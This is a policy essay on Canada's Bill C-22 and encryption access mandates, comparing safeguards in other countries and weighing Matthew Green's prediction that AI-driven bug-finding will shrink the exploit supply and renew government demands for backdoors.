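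Public Safety Canada's main defence of Bill C-22 is that it does not require backdoors, since providers may decline anything that would introduce a systemic vulnerability. The department made this argument in briefing notes in May, according to anoni.net's *Senate committee review of Canada's Bill C-22* (2026). By November, a Citizen Lab researcher was arguing that AI-driven threats had changed significantly since June. The dates of three events support this. The AI attack on the HAWK signature scheme came in July, Britain's cyber agency saw AI-assisted attacks rise from September, and the NSA warned about current encryption the day before the Senate's final vote.

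On that last day, Senator Yuen Pau Woo proposed an amendment to stop the authorities from using Part 2 to make providers decrypt information or weaken any electronic protection, including end-to-end encryption. Senators rejected it 49 to 13. Geist (2026), in *I Obviously Believe It Can*, recounts that Senator Tony Dean called the amendment an attempt to erode powers the police had sought for more than two decades, then said it was unnecessary because the bill did not touch end-to-end encryption. When Senator Paula Simons asked how the amendment could be both harmful and redundant, Dean replied that he obviously believed it could be.

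Dean's two claims are easier to reconcile than they seem in that exchange. Woo's wording would also have protected companies that hold their customers' keys, as Apple does for standard iCloud backups, so it could have blocked access unrelated to end-to-end encryption. But the bill's supporters could have offered a narrower amendment that protected only end-to-end encryption, and by Dean's own account the police would have lost nothing from it.

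Another supporter, Senator Pierre Dalphond, said the decryption clause followed CALEA and asked why Canada should demand less of Meta, Google, Apple, Microsoft and Signal than the United States does. The comparison fails because CALEA exempts messaging services. Khoo and her colleagues add that neither the United States nor New Zealand requires companies to retain metadata, although the Canadian government has presented its plan as catching up with its Five Eyes partners. They also cite a leaked NSA document describing how the agency exploits lawful-interception systems in other countries. A Canadian system could therefore be a target for friendly intelligence services as well as hostile ones.

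Signal told committees in both chambers that it would leave Canada rather than compromise its service. Apple has warned that the bill could force companies to build encryption backdoors, MacRumors reported. If Signal left, Canadians would lose a service that had protected its users' messages from Salt Typhoon, though intruders would gain no new way into its app.

The Senate passed the bill by 58 votes to 6, with three abstentions, and the House must now consider the amendments. The government supported eight of the eleven that the Senate committee adopted. It opposed requiring the cabinet and the minister to be satisfied that each obligation is necessary and proportionate. That requirement may protect the public better than the vulnerability test, because it would apply even when a risk was not "substantial". It would also give officials more reason to ask how a mechanism's danger will grow,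 because they would have to weigh that danger against the mechanism's benefit.

### Safeguards in other countries

Neither CALEA nor Britain's Investigatory Powers Act has an exception for systemic vulnerabilities, according to Geist. Without such an exception, Britain could secretly order Apple to provide access to encrypted backups worldwide. American carriers must keep their wiretap functions, but the FCC has withdrawn its ruling that CALEA required them to secure the rest of their networks.

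Australia's Assistance and Access Act of 2018 lets the authorities ask companies for voluntary help, order them to use abilities they already have, or order them to build new ones. No order may require a company to introduce a systemic vulnerability, which the Act defines as one that affects a whole class of technology. The definition excludes a weakness introduced selectively into devices or services connected with a particular person. Even then, an order may not create a material risk of outsiders gaining access to other people's secure information.

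For example, if police joined one suspect's chats as a hidden participant, the weakness would be selective and would not affect a whole class of technology. It would be harder to decide whether the power to add hidden participants created a material risk for everyone else. An official might say it did not if only a handful of states could abuse that power today, but the answer could change once agents made the same attack easy. Like the Canadian bill, the Act does not set a period over which to judge the risk.

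Australia has a better procedure for reviewing orders to build something new. A company facing one can request an assessment by a technical expert and a former judge, and the Attorney-General must consider their report. But the definition is still vague, and Australia's privacy commissioner repeatedly asked for clarification of terms such as "whole class of technology". Apple warned that the government might order a company to make a smart speaker eavesdrop, or to build a tool that unlocked one user's device, whether or not the tool could unlock others. As of late 2024, nobody had publicly reported an order to build a new capability, so these disputes remain mostly theoretical.

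The European Union is at an earlier stage. The European Commission's 2025 roadmap on access to data promised a separate technology roadmap on encryption for 2026, in which experts would identify and assess ways to give police access while protecting cybersecurity and fundamental rights. This research plan imposes no duty on companies, but it could deal with future attackers better than the Canadian and Australian laws do, because the experts could test each idea against more capable agents before anyone drafts a mandate. They could also conclude, as the Carnegie group did for messages in transit, that no promising method exists.

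| Government | Safeguard | Would it catch a mechanism that only future agents could defeat? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, Bill C-22 | No duty to create a substantial risk of unauthorised access | Perhaps, if officials look years ahead | The minister, with the Intelligence Commissioner's approval |
| Australia, 2018 Act | No weakness in a whole class of technology, and no material risk to people other than the target | Perhaps, on the same condition | The Attorney-General, after an expert assessment if the company requests one |
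| European Union, technology roadmap | No legal test yet | Only if the experts choose to consider such agents | The Commission, then Parliament and the member states if it proposes a law |

In January 2026, Ireland's government backed a planned interception law. It would let police and intelligence agencies intercept any modern form of communication and use covert software such as spyware, according to notes that GRC published for the podcast *Security Now*. A test of what companies must build would not cover the spyware, because spyware usually exploits existing flaws. Leaving those flaws open endangers other users, and the agency that wants to exploit a flaw may also be the one that decides whether to report it.

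### Lawful hacking as an alternative to mandates

Some of the best-known critics of access mandates have defended this kind of hacking. Bellovin, Blaze, Sandy Clark and Landau did so in their 2014 paper *Lawful Hacking*, when the FBI wanted to extend CALEA-style duties to internet software. They argued that complex programs will always contain flaws, so police with a court order can get into a suspect's device without anyone adding a new weakness to everyone else's. Hacking also takes effort for each target, which discourages mass surveillance.

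Under the conditions they proposed, police would need legal authority for each operation and would have to keep their tools from spreading beyond the target's device. They also wanted agencies to tell the software's maker about flaws the agencies found or bought, with few exceptions. Reporting a flaw need not end an investigation, because the maker takes time to write a fix and many users are slow to install it.

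Agencies have generally not followed the advice to report the flaws they use, because a flaw is more useful to them while it stays secret. Their purchases also support a market whose other customers include governments that spy on journalists and dissidents. Lawful hacking still has one advantage over a mandate, because the maker is free to fix the flaw as soon as it learns of it.

The 2014 argument depends on a steady supply of flaws and on some delay before users are safe from them. AI could reduce both.

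### Green's prediction

Matthew Green argues in *Everything is about to "go dark"* (2026) that hacking quietly ended the American fight over exceptional access. In 2016 the FBI sought a court order to make Apple help unlock a terrorist's iPhone. Apple refused, and the case ended when an outside company hacked the phone. For the next decade, agencies kept asking for built-in access, but less urgently, because they could buy tools such as GrayKey, which unlocks seized phones, or Pegasus, which breaks into phones remotely.

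Green thinks this period is about to end. Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, and OpenAI and Chinese companies soon showed that their models could also find software flaws. Attackers benefit at first, but software makers are working through decades of old bugs and have begun to check new code with AI before releasing it. He expects that major programs are likely to "run out of remotely-exploitable bugs" within two years.

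Agencies would then lose access to many targets at once and press companies to build backdoors. Green believes expert warnings about security had some influence on the earlier pause, but he fears the pause mostly reflected the supply of hacking tools. New backdoors would weaken American systems just as their makers were finally getting them under control, and Green offers no plan to prevent this.

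*How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (Schneier, 2026) supports the first part of Green's prediction. Mozilla used Mythos to find 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser and fixed them, and Schneier expects such automatic repair to become a normal part of software development. But Firefox has a well-funded maker and updates itself. In Anthropic's wider Project Glasswing, repairs have lagged far behind discoveries. If Green is right, his prediction will probably come true first for phones and browsers from large companies. That would be a problem for the police, because most suspects use those products.

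### Whether the bugs will run out

People who find flaws for a living disagree about this. Begeek's *IA et cybersécurité* (2026) reports that Luna Tong, who has worked for two companies known for developing hacking tools for governments, agrees with Green and calls the present a gold rush that will not last. Paolo Stagno of Crowdfense, a company in the same market, says no state will give up surveillance.

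Four other people with experience in the business expect AI to find the easy bugs faster and leave the complex ones that governments pay most for. Hamid Kashfi, founder of the security company DarkCell, guesses that for every bug AI finds and reports, there are probably 20 others it does not. He gives no data for the figure, and people who sell hacking tools have an interest in believing their trade will survive.

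Even if Kashfi is right, his ratio describes the number of flaws at one moment, and Green's prediction depends on how fast that number falls. If a program has 20 unreported flaws and AI helps its makers remove half of those left each year, fewer than one would remain on average after five years. But if new code also adds five flaws a year, the number settles at about ten.

Eva Galperin of EFF notes that people now use AI to write software quickly, which introduces new bugs, while repairs remain slow. She thinks attackers currently have the advantage, but she still expects governments to renew their demands for exceptional access.

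An agency may also lose access long before every flaw is fixed, because breaking into a modern phone usually requires combining several. Suppose an attack needs one flaw at each of three stages, and the chance of having a usable one is 90% at each stage. If the stages are independent, the chance of a complete attack is 0.9^3, or about 73%. If AI reduces the chance at each stage to 50%, the chance of a complete attack falls to 0.5^3, or about 13%. So even if Kashfi is right that many flaws remain, most of the agencies' attacks could stop working.

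Makers can also remove flaws without finding them one at a time. Two researchers who sell undisclosed bugs told reporters that they worried less about AI than about new protections in devices. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says that memory-safe programming languages eliminate whole classes of the vulnerabilities spyware depends on. It also warns that the spyware industry is ready to use offensive AI, so agencies' suppliers will be searching with better tools too. *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes this as a possible competition between agencies and the AI systems that software makers use.

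Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, thinks phones and laptops without bugs are still far off. She expects pressure for backdoors to return when finding a flaw becomes much harder, but not before the next American presidential election, in November 2028. Green's two years end in August 2028, so the two may disagree by only a few months, though Moussouris gave only an earliest date and the pressure could return much later.

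### Whether scarcer bugs would bring more mandates

Green's history fits the United States better than other countries. Canada introduced Bill C-22 a month before Anthropic announced Mythos, and Dean said the police had wanted such powers for more than 20 years. Britain sent its first order to Apple in January 2025. Companies were selling hacking tools to governments throughout this period, so the tools did not remove the demand for mandates. AI cannot have caused the Canadian bill or the British order, because both came before Mythos.

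Hacking tools have not solved the problem of encryption for ordinary American investigators either. In most of the 2025 wiretaps that encountered encryption, officials could not read the messages. A shortage of exploits would probably affect intelligence agencies and major investigations most, because governments can justify buying expensive tools for them. Intelligence agencies also have more influence over ministers than local police do, which makes Green's political prediction plausible, though nobody can test it yet.

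Agencies could instead rely more on metadata, informants and unencrypted backups, or concentrate on phones they have seized. Green predicts a shortage of remotely exploitable bugs, but an investigator holding a phone can attack it in ways a remote hacker can't. A government could also press companies to delay fixing a flaw, which would leave every user exposed to any criminals who found it.

If governments did turn to mandates, the new mechanisms would be more dangerous relative to everything around them. Suppose an intruder has a 30% chance of reaching someone's messages through ordinary bugs, and an access mechanism adds an independent 5% chance. The total is

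1 − 0.70 × 0.95 = 33.5%,

so the mechanism makes a bad situation slightly worse. If AI then cuts the chance through ordinary bugs to 1%, the total with the mechanism is

1 − 0.99 × 0.95 ≈ 6%,

about six times what it would be without it. Intruders who had lost their other ways in would also have more reason to concentrate on this one, so the 5% might not stay at 5%.

Governments would find it harder to mandate access secretly. Green notes that some might ask for hidden access to spy on other governments, and thinks this will work less well now that AI can search for such weaknesses. The weakness in the GEA-1 phone cipher stayed secret for more than ten years, but a government planning something similar today would have to assume that foreign AI agents could examine the product as soon as it went on sale. Some foreign governments might respond by abandoning American software, which would hurt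 the companies that had complied.

Green also expects new backdoors to affect mainly the countries that demand them. That seems too optimistic, since Britain's first order to Apple covered users everywhere. A company that builds an access mechanism for one government may find it cheaper to ship the same code to all its customers and leave the function switched off, as Ericsson did in Athens.
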